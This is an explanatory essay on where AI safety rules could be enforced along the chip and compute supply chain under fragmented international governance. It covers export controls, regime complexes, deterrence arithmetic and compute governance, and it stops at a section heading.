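# Where Safety Rules Can Bind in the AI Supply Chain under Fragmented International Governance

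## The AI supply chain and who governs its parts

The AI supply chain, also called the AI stack, is the sequence of industries that produces AI models. Toolmakers build the machines that print chips, factories use those machines to make processors and memory, and companies install the processors by the thousand in data centres. Developers train models there and sell access to them. Firms in a few countries dominate most stages, and no country makes every input that the most advanced models need.

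Governments and AI companies have promised to test models before release and to report serious incidents, and some people want them to agree on limits to training as well. Safety commitments are obligations like these, which a party can keep or break. The international bodies that claim a say over AI overlap, and none of them ranks above the rest. Governments already license or block shipments at several links of the supply chain, mainly to keep advanced chips from rivals. A control point is a link where some actor can stop, condition or observe what passes. To find the control points where states could attach a safety commitment and enforce it, we first need to know what the links are, who supplies them and whose law applies.

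### From the lithography machine to the hosted model

A chip starts as a disc of silicon, the wafer, on which a factory builds circuits one layer at a time. For each layer the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it, develops the film and etches away the excess material. A lithography machine does the projecting, and its optics limit how small the circuits can be. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the Dutch toolmaker's annual report for 2025, gives the formula that engineers use, the Rayleigh criterion:

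CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here CD is the smallest feature the machine can print, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (how well the optics gather and focus light), and k₁ is a factor for the rest of the process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and have an NA of about 1.35. Standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and have an NA of 0.33. For the same k₁, the EUV machines print features about three and a half times smaller. Chipmakers can narrow the gap by exposing a single layer several times on a DUV machine, but this adds steps and cost.

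ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. In DUV, it has two smaller Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon. ASML's machines are an international product. The company has about 5,100 suppliers and develops its most advanced optics with the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT.

The buyers are fabs, the factories that make chips. Turning a wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months. A fab that makes chips to other companies' designs is called a foundry, and AI depends on foundries because most firms that design AI processors own no factories. According to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), Taiwan's TSMC had 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry. These shares cover all kinds of chips, including those for televisions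 and laptops, so they probably understate AI's reliance on TSMC. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, and Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* reports that it also makes the ones Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft design for themselves.

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, to deliver data fast enough that the processor doesn't sit idle. The established makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A separate stage, called advanced packaging, joins the memory and processor into one unit. TSMC does much of this work in Taiwan.

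The result is an accelerator, a chip built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, held about 70% of the AI chip market in May 2026 by Tom's Hardware's estimate, though its customers are increasingly designing their own chips. Google's are the furthest along. *AI chips*, a running record of the industry by the research group Epoch AI, puts shipments of Google's design at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. China's best-known designer is Huawei.

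Accelerators run in data centres, which supply thousands of them with power, cooling and fast connections. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022. Epoch AI calculated from its data on chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. It also estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

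A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP). Frontier models are the most capable models of their day. American and Chinese models account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train them, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, which draws on an Epoch AI database of notable models. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

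A training run produces a file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone who has the file can run and modify the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights private and sell hosted access, which lets customers use the model by sending requests to the provider's servers. Companies in the United States and China dominate both open-weight releases and hosted access. Hosting is the last part of the chain and far cheaper to enter than any earlier part, because a firm can run an open-weight model on rented accelerators without having trained a model itself.

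### Whose law applies

Every link falls under the law of at least one state, and usually a second state has some hold on it from outside.

| Link | Governments with direct legal power | Governments with reach from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machine | Netherlands, under EU rules; Japan for Nikon and Canon | United States, through American parts and technology |
| Fab | Taiwan, South Korea, China and other host states | United States, through American tools in the fab |
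| Memory and packaging | South Korea, United States, Taiwan | United States, for plants abroad |
| Accelerator | United States; China for Huawei | Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips |
| Data centre | The state where it stands | The operator's home state; the United States as the source of most chips |
| Training run | The developer's home state and the data centre's host | The cloud provider's home state |
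| Model weights | The developer's home state | Any state where someone holds a copy |
| Hosted service | The provider's home state | States where its customers live |

Outside governments exert much of their influence through export controls. An export licence is a government's permission to send a listed item abroad, or to pass listed technology to a foreign person. Officials can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it, and a company that ships a listed item without one breaks the law. ASML, for instance, needs a licence to send even its better DUV machines outside the European Union.

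A licence requirement ordinarily covers goods that leave the territory of the state that imposes it. The American foreign direct product rule also covers certain goods made abroad, if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Whether the rule applies depends too on where the goods are going and who will receive them. If a foundry in Taiwan uses American tools to make a processor for a Chinese company on Washington's list of restricted parties, the foundry may need a licence from the US Department of Commerce to deliver it, even though the chip never enters the United States.

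Other states can write rules of this kind when foreign factories depend on something they supply. In 2025 China extended its controls on rare earths to foreign products containing these metals, which are used in the magnets in ASML's machines. ASML reports that China then suspended its restrictions on rare-earth exports until 10 November 2026 under a trade agreement with the United States.

Neither the United States nor China is self-sufficient. The United States designs most accelerators but relies on Taiwan to make them, using Dutch machines. China has its own designers, foundries and cloud companies but no maker of EUV machines. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate comes from a model of how a crisis over Taiwan or a trade rupture would affect each economy. Because it is only a ratio,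 US exposure could still be large.

### What "sovereign AI" means

Many governments dislike depending on foreign suppliers for a technology they consider strategic, and their programmes to reduce that dependence are usually called "sovereign AI". *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) defines sovereign AI as a state's ability to govern the AI systems that matter to it under its own law, with enough practical freedom over data, computing power, models and safety controls. The paper treats this ability as a matter of degree, ranging from full domestic control to managed reliance on foreign providers.

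Syed and colleagues put state-led commitments across the Global South at more than $200 billion between 2024 and 2026, though they warn that spending figures for such projects are often incomplete or promotional. India has deployed 34,381 graphics processors, the most common kind of accelerator, through 14 cloud providers. Saudi Arabia has committed to 18,000 Nvidia chips. The United Arab Emirates has launched a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts and 2.5 million Nvidia chips, backed by a group that includes the American companies OpenAI and Oracle. Some of these plans are still only announcements. Both Gulf states are also relying on Nvidia, an American company, for the chips meant to make them more independent.

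Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls "sovereignty" an ambiguous term and describes a growing market in sovereignty products, whose sellers include Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), written in a personal capacity by an engineer at the network-equipment maker Ciena, removes some of the ambiguity by distinguishing legal from operational sovereignty. Legal sovereignty consists of jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership. Operational sovereignty is the ability to monitor the machines, decide what they should do and carry out that decision. A government may well have a sound legal claim to a data centre but no staff who could run it.

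Almost no country looks likely to become fully self-sufficient in AI. The Washington think tank Brookings (2026) finds concentrated choke points at every layer of the supply chain, from minerals to applications. It instead recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government maps what it depends on at each layer, then spreads its purchases over more suppliers and partners. A state that follows this advice still builds data centres and trains models at home but keeps buying the inputs abroad.

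### Three senses of control over one data centre

A country can "have" computing power in at least three senses. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, distinguishes between the amount of AI hardware on the country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors.

A hypothetical data centre outside Warsaw, owned by a French cloud company and running Nvidia accelerators, is subject to Polish, French and US authority. Because it is in Poland, Polish inspectors can enter it and Polish courts can order it to shut. Because its owner is French, the French government can give orders to the company's directors wherever the servers are. US export law applied when Nvidia sold the chips, still applies if the owner wants to resell them to a restricted buyer, and will apply again when the owner orders replacements.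 The hardware is not wholly American, however, because TSMC made the chips in Taiwan.

International lawyers call the first two claims the territorial principle, which gives a state jurisdiction over conduct within its borders, and the nationality principle, which gives it jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines how often the two principles point to different governments. It covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, using data up to the third quarter of 2024, and records who operates each one. It defines an operator as a company that runs the facility or provides cloud services from it, whether or not it owns the building.

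American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects reported as having AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects and accounted for 5% of the investment, probably an underestimate given how little China publishes. These numbers are rough because investment stands in for computing capacity, which few projects disclose, and because the researchers could not identify the operators of 53% of the projects, representing 36% of the investment. The American share could be noticeably higher than 48% if some of the unknown operators are American.

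The three senses also produce quite different maps of the world. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on an Oxford study of nine large public cloud providers, which found AI accelerators in 132 of their cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) across 33 countries. The United States had 26 of these regions, China 22 and the EU 27. These counts are similar but don't measure the size of the sites, and Epoch AI's customs-based estimate gives the United States 72% of the computing power. When the researchers required domestic ownership as well as domestic location, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualified. Most of the chips came from Nvidia. The study excluded smaller local providers, so it may miss some domestic capacity.

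All three senses occasionally coincide. Huawei, a Chinese company, has a data centre at Horinger, in China's Inner Mongolia region, that uses its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Several governments can hold valid claims over a site like the one outside Warsaw at the same time, but a valid claim does not guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues argue that whether a state can obtain the data or restrict what the chips do depends on its power to enforce, the company's willingness to cooperate and what the governments involved have already agreed.

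## Regime complexes and what overlap does to enforcement

Governments have already agreed on a good deal about AI, but in many separate bodies, none of which can settle conflicts between its rules and another's. Political scientists call this arrangement a regime complex. A regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow in one area, such as civil aviation. Several regimes form a complex when they partly overlap on one subject and have no agreed hierarchy.

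### The absence of hierarchy

Kal Raustiala and David Victor coined the term "regime complex" in 2004 while studying the rules on plant genetic resources. They defined it as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue ...". In *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009), Alter and Meunier distinguished regimes that overlap from those that run in parallel and those that nest inside one another. They doubted that the distinction matters much to politics, because international law does not by default rank one treaty above another.

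Within a country, a court, a legislature or an election can usually decide which of two conflicting rules prevails. States have no agreed way to do this among themselves, and *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) treats that lack as the central feature of a regime complex. One body can undermine or replace what another decides, and the paper concludes that instability is the basic condition of such systems.

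Amandine Orsini, Jean-Frédéric Morin and Oran Young objected to this part of the definition in 2013, calling it ambiguous and unnecessary. They required instead that the institutions interact. Alter and Raustiala answer that overlapping authority is enough, since rules will clash whether or not the institutions interact. If a complex may contain a senior body, overlap weakens enforcement only where no such body exists. AI has no senior body, so the problem arises under either definition.

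*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) places international arrangements on a continuum. At one end, integrated institutions regulate a whole subject through comprehensive, hierarchical rules. At the other, many institutions work on the subject with no core and hardly any links between them. Regime complexes lie in between, with connections among their parts but no overall design.

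Keohane and Victor give three explanations for why states end up with a regime complex. The functional explanation is that climate change is several problems. Cutting emissions means getting reluctant states to act, whereas solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by deflecting sunlight) requires restraining states that might act too readily, and one institution would struggle to do both. The strategic explanation is that states form clubs, limited groups that share a benefit among members and withhold it from outsiders. Members guard a club that serves them and see little gain in negotiating a larger arrangement, although the leading states still want some links between issues. The organisational explanation is that countries take up a problem at different times, and the early ones build institutions to suit themselves that are hard to change later.

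A regime complex can work well or badly, and Keohane and Victor offer six criteria for judging one:

- Coherence: the parts reinforce one another.
- Accountability: states, publics and other audiences can hold the institutions to standards and penalise failure.
- Effectiveness: parties comply reasonably well, and the rules are worth complying with.
- Determinacy: parties can readily find out what the rules require.
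- Sustainability: only a large shock would overturn the arrangement.
- Epistemic quality: the rules fit the scientific evidence, and the institutions can revise them.

None of these six criteria requires a body at the top, so a complex could in principle score well on all of them. But Keohane and Victor argue only that a good complex can outperform any comprehensive regime that states would actually accept. They concede that an ideal comprehensive regime would do better. In the published version of their paper (Keohane and Victor 2011), they add that they see little reason to expect the climate complex to cut emissions fast enough to meet the usual goals.

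### How governments exploit overlap

Forum shopping means choosing, among overlapping institutions, the one most likely to give the result one wants. Alter and Meunier take an example from Judith Kelley's work on election monitoring, where regional organisations and charities built up their own missions alongside the UN. Some governments invited the monitors they expected to be friendly, obstructed the others, and then used the differences between the reports to defend suspect elections. Kelley also saw a benefit in the competition, because fewer governments might have let monitors in at all if the UN had made itself the leading monitor.

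Regime shifting is more ambitious because it moves rule-making to another body in order to change the rules everywhere. Helfer (2009), in *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System*, examines the strategy in intellectual property, where developing countries used it over drug patents. These countries had lost ground in the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose TRIPS agreement obliges members to protect patents. They turned to the World Health Organization and other bodies, encouraged them to speak up for public health, and then invoked those statements at the WTO to negotiate exceptions. TRIPS stayed largely intact, but poorer countries secured more flexibility than American and European patent holders may have wanted.

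Institutions can also make incompatible claims to final authority. Article 103 of the UN Charter puts the Charter above other treaties, while the EU's Court of Justice holds that EU law and human rights obligations override conflicting international law. These claims conflicted in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a UN Security Council committee put on a terrorism sanctions list in 2001. The EU froze his assets, as the Security Council required. In 2008 the court struck down the EU measure as it applied to Kadi, because he had not had a fair chance to contest it. This left EU governments with conflicting demands from the court and the Security Council, and no third body could settle the dispute.

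Overlap doesn't always lead to conflict. The political scientist Christina Davis suspects that real chances to shop among forums are rarer than scholars imagine, and Alter and Meunier expect complexity to matter little where states broadly agree on a problem and its solution. The United States, China and the EU often disagree about AI, so complexity matters there.

### Who has made rules for AI

The table lists the main international efforts on AI, followed by three examples of domestic or EU law.

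| Source | Content | Whom it legally binds |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | Ethical principles, with the support of all 193 member states | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue (2025) | Reports on the evidence; talks among governments | Nobody |
| OECD principles (2019) | Principles for trustworthy AI, on which the G20 drew | Nobody |
| G7 code of conduct (2023) | Guidance for developers of advanced models | Nobody; companies volunteer |
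| AI summits (since 2023) | Joint declarations and a scientific report | Nobody |
| National AI safety institutes (since 2023) | Model testing and research | Usually nobody; developers cooperate by agreement |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Chinese proposals for international governance | Nobody |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Promises of outside testing and incident alerts | Nobody |
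| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI | States that ratify it |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Duties that rise with the risk of a system | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Limits on what chatbots may produce, among other duties | Companies that offer such services to the public in China |
| California's SB 53 (in force since 2026) | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Large developers of frontier models |

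The most widely supported instruments require little of states. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer than a quarter of the states that backed the UNESCO recommendation had worked with UNESCO on its proposed implementation tools. The others faced no penalty. General principles also allow opposite policies. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI, yet Roberts and colleagues point out that the EU's version of fairness involves bans on facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise a person's ethnicity.

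The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and it opened the convention to countries outside Europe. States that ratify must implement it in domestic law, though Roberts and colleagues warn that ratification of the Council's treaties has historically been slow. The convention also has limited reach into frontier development. Article 3 lets parties exclude activities that protect national security and exempts most research on systems not yet available for use, so most training runs would probably fall outside the convention.

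According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, whose laws matter most to frontier training because the two countries account for nearly all of it.

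Voluntary technical standards can later acquire legal force. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish such standards for AI, and a legislature can make compliance compulsory or treat it as evidence that a company obeyed the law. The EU relies on standards bodies to fill in parts of its AI Act. Roberts and colleagues see an incentive problem, because companies have the least to gain from strict protections.

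Penalties for companies come almost entirely from domestic and EU law. These laws reach across borders only where a company has a reason to submit to them. An American developer accepts the EU's rules, and the risk of a fine, because it wants European customers. If it gives up those customers, the EU has much less power over it.

### Whether one body should take charge

In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an agency for superintelligence modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) reports that the search for a single institution had faded within a year, and argues that a regime complex suits AI better.

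Klein and Patrick give practical reasons for a regime complex. Assessing the science, setting standards, sharing the benefits with poorer countries and managing security threats call for different members. A standards body needs companies to take part, whereas some security work may be possible only among a few governments that trust one another. Treaties are also slow, and a complex can start with voluntary norms. Klein and Patrick see drawbacks too. Institutions may duplicate each other's work or leave gaps between them, and dissatisfied states may turn to whichever forum suits them or set up rival ones, which Klein and Patrick consider particularly common between adversaries such as the United States and China. They recommend wider participation where possible, and approve of Britain's decision to invite China to the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023.

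Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp had weighed the question in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They thought a central body would have more political power and waste less effort, and might deter forum shopping if it were designed well. But they also thought it could be slow and brittle, and would have trouble combining strict rules with wide membership. They concluded that a good central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

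Roberts and colleagues call the present arrangement a "weak" regime complex. Some institutions are linked (the G7's work drew on the OECD's, for instance), but most work alone. This does little harm when they cover very different subjects, such as autonomous weapons and business standards, but more when several write competing sets of basic principles. They identify two obstacles to a stronger regime complex. The first is that states see AI as a source of advantage and have no common authority to reassure them about one another's intentions. The second is that the institutions that might reduce this mistrust face their own difficulties, including more member states to satisfy, harder problems and overlapping mandates. Roberts and colleagues therefore propose improving coordination among existing bodies and giving them more capacity.

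Such reforms could make the rules more coherent and more determinate, to use Keohane and Victor's terms, but it is less clear that they would make anyone comply. Even the central agencies that reformers take as models have modest powers. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes two UN agencies, one for civil aviation and one for shipping. The aviation agency audits how states carry out its standards, and its members can suspend a state's vote. The most serious penalty for an airline that breaks the rules is exclusion from member states' airspace, which those states are supposed to enforce themselves. The shipping agency also audits its members but lacks even minimal enforcement provisions.

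### Enforcement without a higher authority

A sceptic could argue as follows that safety commitments in a regime complex cannot bind:

1. A rule deters a breach only if the party expects the breach to cost more than it gains.
2. Imposing that cost requires a body that can declare a breach and get others to accept its decision.
3. In a regime complex, no body's decision outranks another's.
4. A party that dislikes one body's decision can therefore find another body, or another rule, that excuses it.
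5. So the party need not expect to pay, and the rule does not deter.

The third premise restates the definition of a regime complex. Alter and Raustiala offer some support for the fourth, noting that a government that complies with one international obligation can claim that the obligation prevents it from doing what critics demand under another. They also cite the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti and the political scientist George Downs, who argue that powerful states can abandon a forum, or threaten to, whenever it refuses their demands. But a convenient alternative has to exist, and other states have to take it seriously. If Davis is right that real choices of forum are fairly rare, the fourth premise holds for only some rules.

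Even if the whole argument holds, it does not show that a central organisation would solve the problem. Keohane and Victor describe the UN climate process as an institutional monopoly, but they find no credible compliance mechanism in it. A single body can be as weak as many overlapping ones if it has nothing to withhold from those who do not comply.

The second premise is the most vulnerable, because some penalties work without anyone's agreement. Keohane and Victor use the example of ocean oil pollution. States adopted MARPOL, a convention against pollution from ships, in 1973 and added a protocol in 1978. Keohane and Victor report that compliance rose sharply once it was in place, because major ports could exclude ships that broke the rules. A shipowner could register a ship in a lenient country, but the ship still had to unload somewhere. In their account, this kind of enforcement works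 when dominant members of a regime can exclude others from a benefit without losing much themselves. Those members' power then makes a legal hierarchy unnecessary.

The same reasoning applies to the AI supply chain. Suppose the Dutch government licensed an EUV machine on condition that the chips made with it go only to data centres that accept safety inspections. A chipmaker that disliked the condition could complain to the WTO or win a sympathetic resolution at the UN, but neither body could supply it with an EUV machine, which only ASML makes. Whoever controls a physical input can penalise others by withholding it, without a ruling from anyone else.

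This reply assumes, among other things, that buyers have no substitute. When several states sell the same product, buyers can shop among suppliers much as governments shop among forums. A condition on DUV machines would need Japan's support as well as the Netherlands', because Nikon and Canon compete with ASML in that market. But if states supply different parts of one product, any of them can stop the sale alone as long as the buyer cannot replace the part it supplies.

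The holder of the input must also be able to see whether the buyer keeps the commitment. A port inspector can board a tanker and check that it has the required tanks. But an official who licenses a lithography machine may be unable to see the training runs that eventually use its chips.

A threat to withhold access or supplies is believable only if whoever makes it can bear the losses from carrying it out. A busy port loses little when it turns away one ship, but a toolmaker such as ASML loses a large sale, and the buyer's government may retaliate. Toolmakers also depend on other suppliers, since ASML's machines contain rare earths, which are subject to Chinese controls.

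The buyer must also believe that complying will get it the input. If the supplier's aim is denial, which means withholding the input from a rival whatever the rival does about safety, the rival gains nothing by complying. Suspicion on this point is already strong. Roberts and colleagues record that at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said American export controls undermined the prospects for international cooperation on AI governance. Existing controls may therefore have made it harder to use the same inputs for safety, even if the legal machinery behind them would suit that purpose.

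Controlling an input does not restrain the party that controls it. MARPOL's port states had accepted the same rules for their own ships, which called at other countries' ports. A government that demands inspections abroad while its own developers avoid them has made no such commitment. Keohane and Victor note that exclusion can cause resentment and resistance even when the incentives are right.

Finally, someone has to write the rule to be enforced. The states in MARPOL had agreed on standards before their ports began turning ships away, so inspectors in different countries looked for much the same things. No international instrument on AI contains a standard for frontier training specific enough for an export official to check. Until states agree on one, a supplier that wanted to attach a safety condition would have to draft it alone, and the buyer would have some reason to call it a pretext.

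## What makes a safety rule binding at a given point

An agreed standard for frontier training would solve only part of the problem, because a rule also needs someone who can detect a breach and impose consequences. Discussions of AI governance often conflate a legal obligation, the power to deny access, and a safety commitment that is kept, though each can exist without the others.

### Obligation, denial and commitment

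A treaty, statute or licence can create a legal obligation even if no one checks compliance. Under the EU AI Act, for example, developers who use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general-purpose model must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But regulators rely mainly on developers to tell them how much computation they used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical means of checking such figures in the EU, the United States or Britain.

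Export controls give the United States real power to deny developers chips, but they impose no safety duty. Since October 2022, it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, with licence requirements based on chip performance. A Chinese developer that tests its models thoroughly gets no more chips than a careless one, so the controls give neither a reason to test.

A safety commitment can also exist without law or force. Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to voluntary standards that include independent audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism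 and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*).

For enforcement, a practical definition of "binding" is more useful than the legal one. A rule is binding in the practical sense when others are likely to notice a breach and the violator would lose more than it gained. An informal promise can meet this definition, for instance if a company's customers would discover a breach and leave. Lawyers call a treaty binding as soon as it is in force, but it may not be binding in the practical sense if it has no inspectors.

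### When a breach does not pay

The practical definition has a simple mathematical form. A rule deters a breach when

p × L > G

Here p is the chance of detection, L is the loss to the violator if caught, and G is the gain from the breach. Suppose a developer has promised to let outsiders test each new model before release. It would gain 10 units by skipping the test and lose 40 if caught. The expected loss is 8 if p is 0.2, which is too small to deter the breach, and 20 if p is 0.5, which is enough. The break-even point is p = 0.25. A larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection, but no penalty is large enough if p is zero.

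L must be the loss the violator actually expects, which may be smaller than the loss written in the agreement. If inspectors catch half of all breaches but the supplier carries out its threat only half the time, the expected loss in the example falls to 10 and no longer exceeds the gain.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a richer case in which two countries agree to pause frontier development. Each country scores 2.5 if both keep the pause. A country that secretly advances scores 3.2 if it gets away with it and 1.0 if the other finds out in time and resumes development too. Undetected cheating therefore scores 0.7 more than complying, and detected cheating scores 2.2 less than undetected cheating. Dividing 0.7 by 2.2 gives the chance of discovery at which cheating stops being worthwhile, about 32%. That rate is far too low to prevent cheating, since a country that cheated anyway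 would still succeed about 68% of the time.

The penalty for cheating in this model is that the other country resumes racing, so it works only if that country prefers racing to waiting. In the example it does, because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting while its rival pulls ahead gives it 0.6. Cheating must also be discovered early enough for the penalty to matter. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but by month 24 it would need only 5.7, because both countries keep adding chips while their models don't improve. Catching a cheat in less time takes more monitoring, and after about month 19 that monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from cooperating. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the date is not a forecast, but the general point that a rule can stop binding even if its text stays the same doesn't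 depend on them.

The basic inequality leaves out at least three things. One is that states and companies usually deal with one another repeatedly, whereas the inequality treats a breach as a one-time decision. A party that values future cooperation has more to lose than the formal penalty, which raises L. This effect weakens if the party expects the agreement to collapse soon.

It also assumes that everyone judges the odds correctly. If the true chance of detection is 0.5 but the developer believes it is 0.2, the developer will skip the test. Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly punish a compliant party with probability f, complying carries an expected loss of f × L, and the condition becomes (p − f) × L > G. With p at 0.5 and f at 0.3, the left side of the example is 8 and the rule fails, even though the inspectors catch as many real breaches as before.

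The hardest problem left out so far is a gain too large for any penalty to match. Even when detection is certain, the penalty L must exceed the gain G, and there is a limit to what anyone can take from a company or a state. A country that gained a decisive lead might also escape punishment. In an extreme case of Gan's model of the pause, where two countries are equally advanced and merely passing the other is decisive, no finite amount of monitoring deters a secret advance.

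Companies face a commercial version of this problem. In Gan's paper on competing laboratories, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule that limits how much of their computing power goes into research. Most of the difference comes from the contest to arrive first. The accord's audits could reduce risk in this model, but they would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speed. Gan set the strength of the contest to produce an assumed pace, so the model can illustrate why a modest fine might fail but cannot measure the size of the real incentive.

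### Power from hubs

Someone still has to impose the loss, and *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states acquire the power to do so from networks that private firms built for other reasons. Its main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments. A group of European and American banks set it up in 1973 to replace slow and insecure telegrams. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Each new member made the service more useful to the others, so banks found it increasingly hard to leave.

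A state with authority over such a hub can use it in two ways. It can collect information that passes through the hub to learn what its adversaries are doing, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub or penalise their use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. "Weaponized interdependence" is the use of either effect to coerce.

A state has this power only if the network runs through a few hubs that others cannot easily avoid, the state has physical or legal jurisdiction over those hubs, and its own laws and agencies allow it to exploit them. If the hubs lie in several countries, their governments have to act together.

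The United States and its allies together met these conditions for SWIFT. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so Washington needed European agreement, but with it they could obtain information and exclude banks. On the internet, the United States had only the panopticon effect. About 97% of traffic between continents travelled through roughly 300 cables, and the United States could require the companies at the hubs to hand over information. Despite its economic and military power, it lacked the chokepoint effect because it had no domestic institutions that would let it order other countries off the network.

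The AI supply chain also has hubs, but the chokepoint and panopticon effects often occur at different links. The Dutch government's control over EUV machines, for instance, lets it deny access but observe little. A cloud company can observe a good deal about how its customers use its chips, but a customer it turns away may find another provider. To enforce a safety rule, a government needs both to see the breach and to withhold something the violator wants, either at one link or by combining several.

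Using a hub for coercion also gives others a reason to avoid that hub. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the infrastructure of international communications and planned to use it against its enemies' economies. Germany responded to Britain's dominance in undersea cables by trying to develop wireless. Farrell and Newman think networks resist this kind of change in the short to medium term, but they don't claim that this resistance lasts longer.

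### Why regulators look to computing power

The usual candidate for a hub in AI is computing power, or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard case for regulating it. The paper starts with compute's importance to frontier models. The amount used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months and grown 350-million-fold in 13 years, because developers found that more compute reliably produced better models. The paper then identifies four properties that make compute easier to regulate than the other inputs.

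Compute is detectable because frontier training needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. Published algorithms lack this property, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up their performance. Finally, a few companies dominate its supply. Sastry and colleagues rated each input, and the trained model that results, on all four properties:

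| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgments, but the contrast between compute and trained models is hard to dispute, because a developer can copy a model in minutes and nobody can copy a chip that way.

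Sastry and colleagues warn that under their own proposal, monitoring could expose private information or trade secrets, and central control over compute would concentrate power with whoever held it. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and controlling compute only when risks are serious enough to justify intervening before harm occurs. They disagree among themselves about which of the policies they describe would be desirable.

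### Doubts about compute

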